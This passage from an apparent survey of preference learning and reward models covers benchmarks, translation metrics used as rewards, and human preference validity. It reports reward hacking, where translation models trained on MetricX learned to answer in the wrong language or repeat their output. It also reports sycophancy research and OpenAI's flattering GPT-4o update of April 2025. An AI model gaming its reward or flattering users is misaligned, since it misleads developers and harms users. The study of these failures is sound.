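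KTO uses the same reward as DPO, r = β log(p(y) / p₀(y)). Its reference point z is an estimate of how far training has moved the system from the starting model on average, also multiplied by β. The losses are

a × (1 − σ(r − z)) for an approved output, and
b × (1 − σ(z − r)) for a disapproved one.

Training raises the probability of approved outputs and lowers that of disapproved ones, relative to this average change. An output far from z, on either the right or the wrong side, has little further effect because σ is nearly flat there. On the wrong side, this can limit the damage from a mistaken label.

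The developer can balance the two kinds of feedback by adjusting the weights a and b. For example, Peng and colleagues found that complaints were about 17 times as common as praise in WildChat, so a developer using that data might give praise correspondingly more weight.

KTO doesn't correct for differences between inputs. A user may press thumbs down because the question was difficult, even though the answer was the best any system could have given. That answer would have won a pairwise comparison, but KTO trains the model to be less likely to produce it.

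### Accuracy on unseen comparisons

The most common test of a preference model measures how often it scores the preferred output higher, using pairs left out of its training data. Random guessing would get 50%. RewardBench 2 makes the test harder by putting one correct answer among three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories, and about 70% are previously unreleased messages from WildChat users. Malik and colleagues found that reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

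Their results from mid-2025 include both scalar reward models, which return only a number, and language models that they prompted to act as judges. The table shows percentages for some of the best models.

| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
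| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The top model is much smaller than most of its rivals. All four do worst on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a simple program could check. The judges in the table are more than a year old, and newer language models may well do better.

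M-RewardBench translates the original RewardBench to test the same skills in other languages. Later papers disagree about how it was translated. *mR3* (2025) describes machine translation into 23 languages with human filtering, while *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes professional human translation into 22. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that the benchmark also has a translation category. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat those in the benchmark's original evaluation.

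A reward model can have high accuracy on such a test even if its scores aren't comparable across languages. If it gave every Hindi answer two points more than the English equivalent, it would still choose correctly between two Hindi answers. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* checks for such shifts by comparing scores for the same content in different languages. Translated prompts also can't show how well a model handles the questions Hindi speakers themselves would ask, or whether its scores match their preferences.

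### How disagreement limits accuracy

If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and the test label comes from one annotator chosen at random, the best a model can do is predict A, which matches the label 70% of the time. In general, the highest possible accuracy is the majority's average share of annotators across the test pairs. If annotators split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, the limit is 75%.

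Collecting more judgements raises the limit. With three annotators per pair and a majority vote, the label matches the preference of the 70% with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

The limit also explains how a model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with one another. Two randomly chosen annotators would give the same answer on the 70–30 pair only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks A would match a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time. The model only has to predict the majority answer, which doesn't require better judgement than the annotators have.

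Peng and colleagues' tests are consistent with such a limit. They compared WildReward with conventional reward models that scored between 84.8% and 95.1% on the original RewardBench, where researchers had checked the labels. None of these conventional models reached 65% at predicting ordinary human preferences. Disagreement probably accounts for part of this drop, but the pairs may also have been closer in quality. Only repeated judgements of the same pairs could separate the two causes.

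Disagreement in the training data is less of a problem, because random errors can average out over many examples. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the more self-consistent annotators, the correlation for their ratings model improved slightly, from −0.22 to −0.23, while the correlation for their comparisons model got slightly worse. But this removed about half of the annotators, so it may have removed as much information as noise.

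### Calibration and benefit to the trained system

A preference model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people make each choice. Among pairs for which it gives the first output a 70% chance, people should prefer that output about 70% of the time. Two models can be equally accurate even if one of them assigns 99% to pairs on which people are almost evenly split. With a calibrated model, a developer can identify close cases and send them to human annotators. Peng and colleagues report that WildReward's accuracy rises with the gap between its two scores, so a developer could use small gaps to find those cases.

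The "Ties" category in RewardBench 2 tests reward models on questions with several correct answers. For example, a system asked to name a colour of the rainbow could correctly answer "red" or "green". The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise reinforcement learning could push the system more strongly towards always saying "red" than towards answering correctly.

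Neither test shows whether a reward model makes a system better. Malik and colleagues examined this in two ways. First, they had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers it picked.

They then used 17 reward models to train a system with PPO. The benchmark could identify poor reward models, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced systems that were about equally good. Some reward models with high scores hardly helped when the reward model and the system had started from different versions of a language model, or when the reward model had learned from a different kind of prompt. A developer may therefore get worse results by downloading the reward model at the top of a leaderboard than by training a new one from the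 system's own starting model.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

### Preference models that write reasons

A scalar reward model outputs a score without explaining it. A generative preference model writes an evaluation, often with a list of criteria, and then names the better output or scores each one. Developers commonly train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final choice matches the human label.

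This reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons are good, so a model could favour the longer answer and then write reasons to justify it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on human comparisons from HelpSteer3, using a language model to turn annotators' written feedback into a reference judgement for each criterion. Training on the final choice alone raised accuracy on that choice from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

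Their alternative, STEP-GRM, adds a second model that is given the two answers and a single criterion, without the overall verdict. Training rewards the main model for each criterion on which its judgement matches the second model's, and also guides it with high-quality lists of criteria. Accuracy rose to 76.7% on the final choice and 65.8% on the criteria. Without the second model, accuracy on the criteria was 56.5%, so most of that improvement came from checking each criterion separately. Even with the full method, about a third of the criterion judgements were wrong, so the written reasons aren't a reliable account of what is wrong with an answer.

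NVIDIA justified using a generative judge by arguing that such judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. Lee and colleagues provide a fairly direct test of this claim, because they trained a scalar model and a generative model from the same 4-billion-parameter language model on the same data. They also built a hybrid called LatentRM. Its first part writes an evaluation, and its second part reads the evaluation and returns a number for each answer. The first part receives a higher reward when its evaluation leads the second part to assign a higher probability to the correct ranking.

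| Test | Scalar | Generative | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training datasets (rank correlation) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| RM-Bench, all pairs | 75.7% | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 61.6% | 75.9% | 81.3% |
| Correctness on difficult tasks | 65.8% | 64.0% | 72.1% |

RM-Bench tests whether a model can recognise the correct answer regardless of style, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer is presented more attractively. The generative model did much better than the scalar one on these pairs. It did slightly worse on the other unfamiliar test, which covers mathematics, science, code and following instructions, so NVIDIA's argument holds for one of the two tests. The hybrid did best on all four measures, but Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

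They also trained a system with each reward model and had a language model compare the results. The system trained with LatentRM beat the one trained with the scalar model 58.5% of the time and the untrained system 56.9% of the time, so training with the scalar model seems to have brought no benefit. The LatentRM system won only 51.5% of comparisons with the system trained with the generative model. With about 1,000 test prompts, that margin could easily be chance.

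More training data can matter as much as written reasons. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model, scores 82.6% on RM-Bench in a table in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), while the STEP-GRM model of the same size reached 75.7%. Chen and colleagues had compared theirs only with older Skywork models. A version of Skywork's Llama-based reward model trained on 40 million pairs reached 96.0%. LatentRM's 82.8% is impressive for a model trained on about 43,000 examples, but it is slower to use because it writes an evaluation before every score. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) finds that most of the best models for long answers are scalar, although generative ones do better on mathematical reasoning.

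Some generative judges can also check facts instead of relying on what they have learned. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model resources including scoring criteria, reference answers and a program for running code. For each task, the judge selects the resources it needs and records its evidence for each criterion before giving a verdict. This could help with precise instructions, where the best models on RewardBench 2 did worst, since a short program can check whether an answer contains the letter u. It would help less with a wedding toast, where the judge still has to predict what people will like.

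## Automatic quality scores as stand-ins for translation users

Someone who asks a chat assistant for a wedding toast can tell whether they like the result, but someone who reads a machine translation because they don't know the original language can usually judge only how well it reads. Suppose a German package leaflet says "Nehmen Sie diese Tabletten nicht auf nüchternen Magen ein" (do not take these tablets on an empty stomach), and a system translates it as "Take these tablets on an empty stomach." A patient who can't read German has no reason to complain, because the English is fluent. The same patient might complain about "These tablets not on empty stomach take", although it is correct. Training on this patient's feedback would therefore reward the dangerous translation.

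Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues warn in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) that users who don't know one of the two languages may trust an invented translation without checking it. Translation researchers therefore often train on scores from a learned metric, a model fitted to the judgements of people who can read both languages.

### From error marks to a training signal

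The process has three stages:

1. Annotators score translations for WMT or mark their errors.
2. Researchers fit a multilingual language model to the resulting scores, usually by minimising the squared error. The model reads the original, the translation and sometimes a human reference translation, and returns a number.
3. A developer uses the number in place of a human judgement, for example to build preference pairs or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

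COMET, one of the best-known metrics, converts the original, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then uses these to predict a score. A later version, xCOMET, also detects individual errors. Google's MetricX predicts an error score from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), the same range as MQM, WMT's most detailed form of error marking. Both xCOMET and MetricX can work without a reference, which is useful in training because most new text has no human translation.

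A learned metric is a preference model, usually fitted to ratings instead of comparisons. The people who gave those ratings can check a translation's accuracy, but they did not need the translation themselves.

Metrics are much better at comparing systems than at comparing single translations. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) reports that on translations from WMT's 2022 competition, MetricX agreed with the annotators about which of two systems was better 85.0% of the time. For two translations of the same segment, where it also had to predict ties, it agreed 58.8% of the time. Many of a metric's errors cancel out when its scores are averaged over a system's translations, but training depends on the scores of single translations.

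### Checking a metric against linguists

Agrawal and colleagues tested several metrics before choosing one to build a preference dataset. They had five systems translate 200 English texts into German and 200 Chinese texts into English. For each language pair, one professional linguist read the five translations of each text together and scored each translation from 0 to 100.

The best metric overall was an average of two sizes of xCOMET. Its rank correlation with the linguist's scores was 0.33 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, which Agrawal and colleagues call "rather low". It picked a translation that the linguist had put first, alone or tied, for 47.0% of the English texts and 48.7% of the Chinese ones. Because of the ties, picking at random would have succeeded roughly 27% and 40% of the time. Always picking Google Translate would have been right for 114 of the 200 Chinese texts, or 57%,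 but choosing that strategy would have required seeing the linguist's scores first.

These figures may understate the metric's accuracy, because the linguists' scores could be unreliable. The study used only one linguist per language pair, so it can't show how far a second would have agreed. The Chinese linguist also marked as many as a quarter of the original sentences as faulty.

The researchers then used the xCOMET average to build MT-Pref, a dataset of 18,000 preference pairs in 18 translation directions. Up to six systems translated each text. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred output, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected output. There were no ties, so every text produced a preference pair even if its translations were equally good.

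They used these pairs to train TowerInstruct-7B, a language model specialised in translation. Their main method was contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a variant of DPO. CPO doesn't compare the system with its starting model, and it adds a term for imitating the preferred translation. On translations out of English, CPO raised the COMET score from 84.3 to 85.1 and the xCOMET score from 85.3 to 86.4. Imitating the preferred translations alone left COMET at 84.3.

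Plain DPO improved the MetricX score more than any other method did, but its chrF score, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference, fell from 52.3 to 49.9. Training had made both the preferred and the rejected translations less likely.

All these scores come from automatic metrics, and xCOMET was also used to choose the training pairs. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that confirming the improvement would require human evaluation. They compared the model with human judgements only indirectly. After CPO, the model gave the linguist's favourite translation a higher probability than the least favourite in 59.5% of cases, up from 53.3%.

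### Fitting a metric to preferences

Tan and Monz think part of the problem is how researchers fit metrics. Minimising the squared error trains a metric to reproduce annotators' harshness or leniency along with their judgements of quality. Tan and Monz's metric, ReMedy, learns from pairs of translations of the same text. It treats the higher-rated translation as preferred and uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the difference between the ratings as a margin. This removes an annotator's harshness or leniency only if the same person rated both translations.

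Tan and Monz built a version of ReMedy on the same small language model as COMET. It agreed with annotators on 85.8% of system pairs, compared with COMET's 82.8%. On single translations the difference was smaller, at 55.4% against 54.5%. A larger version reached 91.2% and 58.9%, well ahead of MetricX at comparing systems and almost level with it at comparing translations.

In the first version, ReMedy's scores kept rising during training and reached an average of 17.18. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this because it keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, and it doesn't penalize scores for being far from zero. Raising both scores equally leaves the loss unchanged, so Tan and Monz's explanation that the loss falls when all scores rise can't be the whole explanation. They also point out that translations often differ only slightly, which can lead the model to exaggerate small differences.

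They solved the problem by adding a penalty for each score r:

0.1 × [max(r − 3, 0)² + max(−3 − r, 0)²].

Scores between −3 and 3 add nothing to the loss, a score of 5 adds 0.4, and a score of 17 adds 19.6. With the penalty, the average score fell to 1.33. Agreement on system pairs rose from 79.6% to 90.9%, and agreement on single translations from 52.2% to 54.9%. Averaging may explain the larger gain for systems, since a few exaggerated gaps can outweigh many small ones in a system's average.

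ReMedy also worked slightly better than xCOMET for choosing training pairs. On the 2022 test set, a system trained on pairs chosen with ReMedy had a BLEU score of 29.8, compared with 28.6 for one trained on pairs chosen with xCOMET. The ReMedy-based system's translations scored marginally higher even on xCOMET. Again, no humans evaluated the trained systems.

### Scoring each step

A single score for a whole translation doesn't show where it went wrong. The leaflet's translation goes wrong at the first word, "Take", where a correct one might start with "Do". Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MT-RewardTree*, built preference pairs for such choices between tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model writes one at a time:

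1. A translation model proposes its two most likely next tokens, such as "Do" and "Take".
2. It completes the translation three times from each token.
3. COMETKiwi, a metric that needs no reference, scores the six translations. The token with the higher average counts as preferred.
4. The process repeats from the preferred token until the translation is complete.

The researchers trained small language models on these pairs with DPO. They scored each token by how much training changed its probability, just as ordinary DPO scores a whole output. Their best model picked the preferred token in 66.0% of test cases, compared with 57.4% when they trained the same model on ordinary pairs of translations. It was 62.8% accurate at comparing whole translations that began differently, while an existing model designed for that task was 77.8% accurate.

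Feng and colleagues avoided the cost of having people judge each token, so their test measures agreement with COMETKiwi. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, scores from two larger versions of COMETKiwi had rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.35 with the linguists' judgments. A model could therefore score perfectly on the token test and still often disagree with a translator.

### Errors that metrics miss

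Tan and Monz also used a test in which one of two translations contains a known type of error. Metrics did poorly when the error was using the wrong language. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no better than guessing, MetricX scored −0.32, so it usually rated the wrong-language translation higher. The larger ReMedy model scored 0.31. Tan and Monz explain that such a translation has the right meaning, which is mainly what these metrics measure.

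Metrics can give high scores to translations in the wrong language, and this weakness matters much more once a system trains on the metric. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained the multilingual model LLaMAX3-8B by reinforcement learning, with MetricX as the only reward and no reference translations. The share of the model's translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% afterwards. In one example, the system should have translated an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX gave a Korean translation −2.36, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), and xCOMET gave it 97.9 out of 100.

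A much smaller model learned to write every translation twice. The researchers believe MetricX treated the second copy as a human reference, which the first copy matched.

Liu and colleagues fixed the reward by adding two checks. If a language detector finds that a translation is in the wrong language, its reward is −25. Otherwise,

reward = MetricX score + 20 × F1,

where F1 measures how well the words of the original and the translation correspond. Suppose the original has 10 words, the translation has 12, and a program finds 9 pairs with similar meanings. Then 9/12 = 0.75 of the translation has a counterpart in the original, and 9/10 = 0.9 of the original has one in the translation. F1 combines the two shares:

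2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82.

Padding lowers the first share, and omissions lower the second. The table shows how each part of the reward affected the translations.

| Reward used in training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.44% | 65 |
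| Human reference translations, for comparison | 0% | 62 |

Across 1,414 translation directions, the full reward raised the model's average score on a version of BLEU from 17.3 to 19.5. Human annotators also favored the new model in the two directions they judged. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred its translation in 42% of cases and the old model's in 24%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The rest were ties. The BLEU gain was smaller for two other models, and only half a point for Qwen3-8B.

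The remedy works for errors that a program can detect separately. It would do little for the leaflet, because leaving out "not" lowers the word-matching score by about as much as leaving out any other word.

### Why the training metric overstates gains

A metric's score for a translation reflects both the translation's quality and the metric's error. Training rewards a system for a higher score, whether it comes from better quality or from an error in the system's favour. The score therefore tends to rise more than the quality does.

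Liu and colleagues' results show how misleading this can be. They varied the weight of the word-matching score from 0 to 25 and evaluated each version of the model, giving any translation in the wrong language the lowest score. With a weight of 0, the average MetricX score was the best, at −4.4, but BLEU was the lowest, at 12.9. With a weight of 20, MetricX fell to −5.3 and BLEU rose to 19.7. Choosing by MetricX would therefore have meant picking the version that BLEU ranked last. The researchers chose by BLEU, because training can't exploit a simple word count in the same way as the metric that supplies the reward.

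Evaluating with a different learned metric helps only if it makes different errors from the first. Many of these metrics have the same WMT judgements in their training data, so they can make the same errors, as MetricX and xCOMET did with the Korean translation.

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by Google's translation researchers, lets readers compare metric gains with human judgements. The researchers first trained Gemma 3, a general language model, largely on translations by Gemini, another Google model. Gemini wrote 128 versions of each text, and the researchers used MetricX to choose among them. They then used reinforcement learning with several rewards, including MetricX and AutoMQM, a language model trained on WMT's error marks. AutoMQM marks errors in new translations, so training could penalise the specific words that were wrong.

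For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average MetricX error score across 55 language pairs fell 24%, from 4.04 to 3.09, and every pair improved. COMET, which was not among the rewards, also improved, from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators then marked errors in translations of texts from WMT's 2025 competition, covering ten language pairs. Lower scores in the table mean fewer or less serious errors.

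| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
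| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The 27B model did better than Gemma 3 on seven of the ten language pairs, equally well on the two pairs into German, and worse from Japanese into English because it mistranslated more names. The average human error score fell by only 9%, while the average MetricX error score fell by 24%. The two averages cover different languages and texts, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much MetricX overstated the gain. From English into German, though, the MetricX error score fell from 1.63 to 1.19 while the translators found no improvement.

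The conflict is clearer for the smaller model. Across the 55 pairs, the 12B TranslateGemma scored better than the 27B Gemma 3 on both MetricX and COMET. The translators found the 12B model better on two of their ten pairs, equal on one and worse on seven. Using COMET as an independent check would therefore not have revealed the problem.

### What metrics offer and what they leave out

The best argument for metrics is that they draw on knowledge users lack. A bilingual annotator can spot a missing "not" in a translated leaflet when the patient reading it can't, and a metric fitted to thousands of judgements by such annotators will catch some of these errors.

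Metrics also make large datasets practical. Agrawal and colleagues' linguists each took 10 to 11 hours to score 1,000 translations. At that pace, scoring six translations for each of MT-Pref's 18,000 texts would take more than 1,000 hours. Reinforcement learning also needs scores for new translations throughout training.

A metric can also score languages for which nobody has collected judgements. MetricX is built on a language model trained on text in 101 languages, and Liu and colleagues argue that it can therefore reliably evaluate translations into less common ones. Yet they trusted BLEU more for these languages when choosing between versions of their own model. Tan and Monz found ReMedy slightly weaker than MetricX and xCOMET on part of the 2024 data, mostly for English into Hindi and Icelandic, but better than MetricX and COMET on two pairs with very little data, English–Livonian and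 Yakut–Russian. Weak metrics can still be useful where translation is already poor. TranslateGemma's largest improvement relative to its starting score, according to human translators, was for Marathi, a language with relatively little training data.

The more basic limitation is that a metric receives the original, the translation and perhaps a reference, but no information about who will read the translation or why, so a rough translation gets the same score whether or not it is good enough for the user's purpose. A metric also can't score a translation higher for using a company's preferred wording, such as the Hindi spelling of "enter" in Amazon's style guide, unless someone adds the company's preference to the metric's information.

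The user's situation matters especially in simultaneous translation, where a system starts translating before the sentence has ended. Waiting for more words usually makes the translation more accurate, but listeners also want it quickly. *SimulPL* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws on studies of interpreting to identify five things listeners want: an accurate and fluent translation, the word order of the original where possible, an emphasis on the main points, simple sentences and no unnecessary delay.

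They asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write translations that met the first four preferences, and paired these with the original reference translations as the rejected outputs. To deal with delay, they trained the system to decide after each word whether to continue or wait for more of the source. A modified version of DPO adjusted both these decisions and the wording, and encouraged the system to translate as much as it could from what it had already received.

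When translating from Chinese into English, the new system scored 23.7 BLEU at the shortest delays, while a system trained on the same data with ordinary DPO scored 14.8. At the longest delays, the scores were almost equal, at 30.0 and 29.5. Qualified interpreters also preferred the new system's translations more often at short, medium and long delays.

However, Yu and colleagues took the preferences from earlier research, used language models to write the examples, and had interpreters, not listeners, evaluate the translations. Their automatic measure of emphasis on the main points is also crude. It divides the length of the translation by the length of the original, and a lower ratio counts as better, so the leaflet's translation would score better if it left out the words "do not".

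## When the response people choose is not the one that serves them

The patient who can't read the German leaflet would probably choose the fluent but wrong translation, and choose it again a week later. The choice is reliable because the patient makes it consistently, but it isn't valid because it doesn't reflect the patient's need to take the tablets safely. The agreement coefficients in earlier sections measure only reliability.

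Reliability still matters, since a choice that changes at random isn't evidence of what anyone needs. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers switched their recorded preference to the other answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that before combining annotators' answers, developers should check whether those answers express preferences at all. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also change some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure.

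Economists face a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. According to *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), they check whether the question describes the choice clearly (content validity), whether answers change as theory predicts (construct validity), and whether stated values match real payments (criterion validity). For chat answers, researchers could test construct validity by inserting a factual error and seeing whether ratings fall. They could test criterion validity by comparing ratings with what happened after users followed the advice.

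The argument for training on people's choices assumes that people can tell which answer is better, that they choose that answer, and that the preference model learns why they chose it.

### Errors behind confident wording

Annotators can't penalise a mistake they don't notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to make some sound authoritative and others cautious. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves.

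The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than the ordinary texts did. The researchers found fewer in the cautious texts, perhaps because those texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers had predicted the effect of assertiveness, and they acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

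Another group rated overall quality and gave more assertive texts higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although this could partly be because better texts sound more assertive. In a separate test on 900 texts, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals to answer did. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

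Specialist knowledge doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested programmers on AI-written postconditions, which state what must be true after a piece of code has run. They recognised 73.9% of the correct ones but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Someone who judged at these rates, and guessed when both postconditions seemed right or both seemed wrong, would pick the correct one from a pair

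(0.739 + 0.490) / 2 ≈ 61% of the time.

Talking to an assistant can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered questions and then discussed some of them, for an average of 1.2 minutes per conversation, with an assistant that sometimes argued for a false answer. On the final questions, participants' confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 50% to 47%.

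People sometimes reject confident claims, though. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people in a lie-detection experiment disagreed more with an AI's accusations of lying as its stated confidence rose.

### Agreement and flattery

Someone who can tell which answer is better may still choose the one that is nicer to hear. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or useful.

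Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of this tendency in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the data Anthropic collected for its early assistant. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

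where φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply annotators chose. But the effects were small. With everything else equal, no feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators favoured truthful replies too.

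This analysis does not distinguish agreement with a user who is right from agreement with one who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by using a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. Its judgments matched human labels about 92% of the time. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the last column of the table shows how much more often people preferred the reply that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

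| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference for mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

When two replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not generally teach models to flatter, although a model trained on many valid claims could still learn that agreement is rewarded. They work at Meta, which also collected Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest bias. The Arena result is less reassuring because voters there clearly favoured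 replies that validated mistaken moral claims.

Experiments can isolate the effect better than existing datasets. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chat model over eight turns. The table shows how much sycophantic responses changed participants' average answers on seven-point scales.

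| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

For real conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in rated quality was 0.27 to 0.66. People therefore gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. It is easier to tell whether this harmed them in the imagined disputes, where other people had judged who was at fault, than in the real ones, where some participants may have been right.

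The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition. People may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide evidence for this by including a model's default behaviour. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without style instructions and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

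In the user studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions, and 198 others used one to improve emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. The default already agreed with users' opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so extra flattery may have added little.

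*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit. Participants rated neutral or affirming replies higher in quality than critical ones, but ratings fell when the replies became sycophantic. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that reasoning and nuance were the strongest predictors of which response people scored highest.

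### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because OpenAI trains on several reward signals together, adding one can reduce the influence of the rest. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Its account doesn't compare the model with and without the thumbs signal, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem the ratings caused.

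The model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The trial therefore measured much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded in training, and was poorly suited to detecting when users approved of worse answers. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

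By 27 April OpenAI had seen enough of the model in use to change the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when user metrics look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates.

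OpenAI admitted in its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It still thinks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up ratings at all.

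### Length and formatting

A preference model can learn to reward the wrong feature even when people choose well. Suppose annotators prefer answers with more relevant detail. These answers also tend to be longer, and since length is easier to detect than relevance, the model may learn to reward length.

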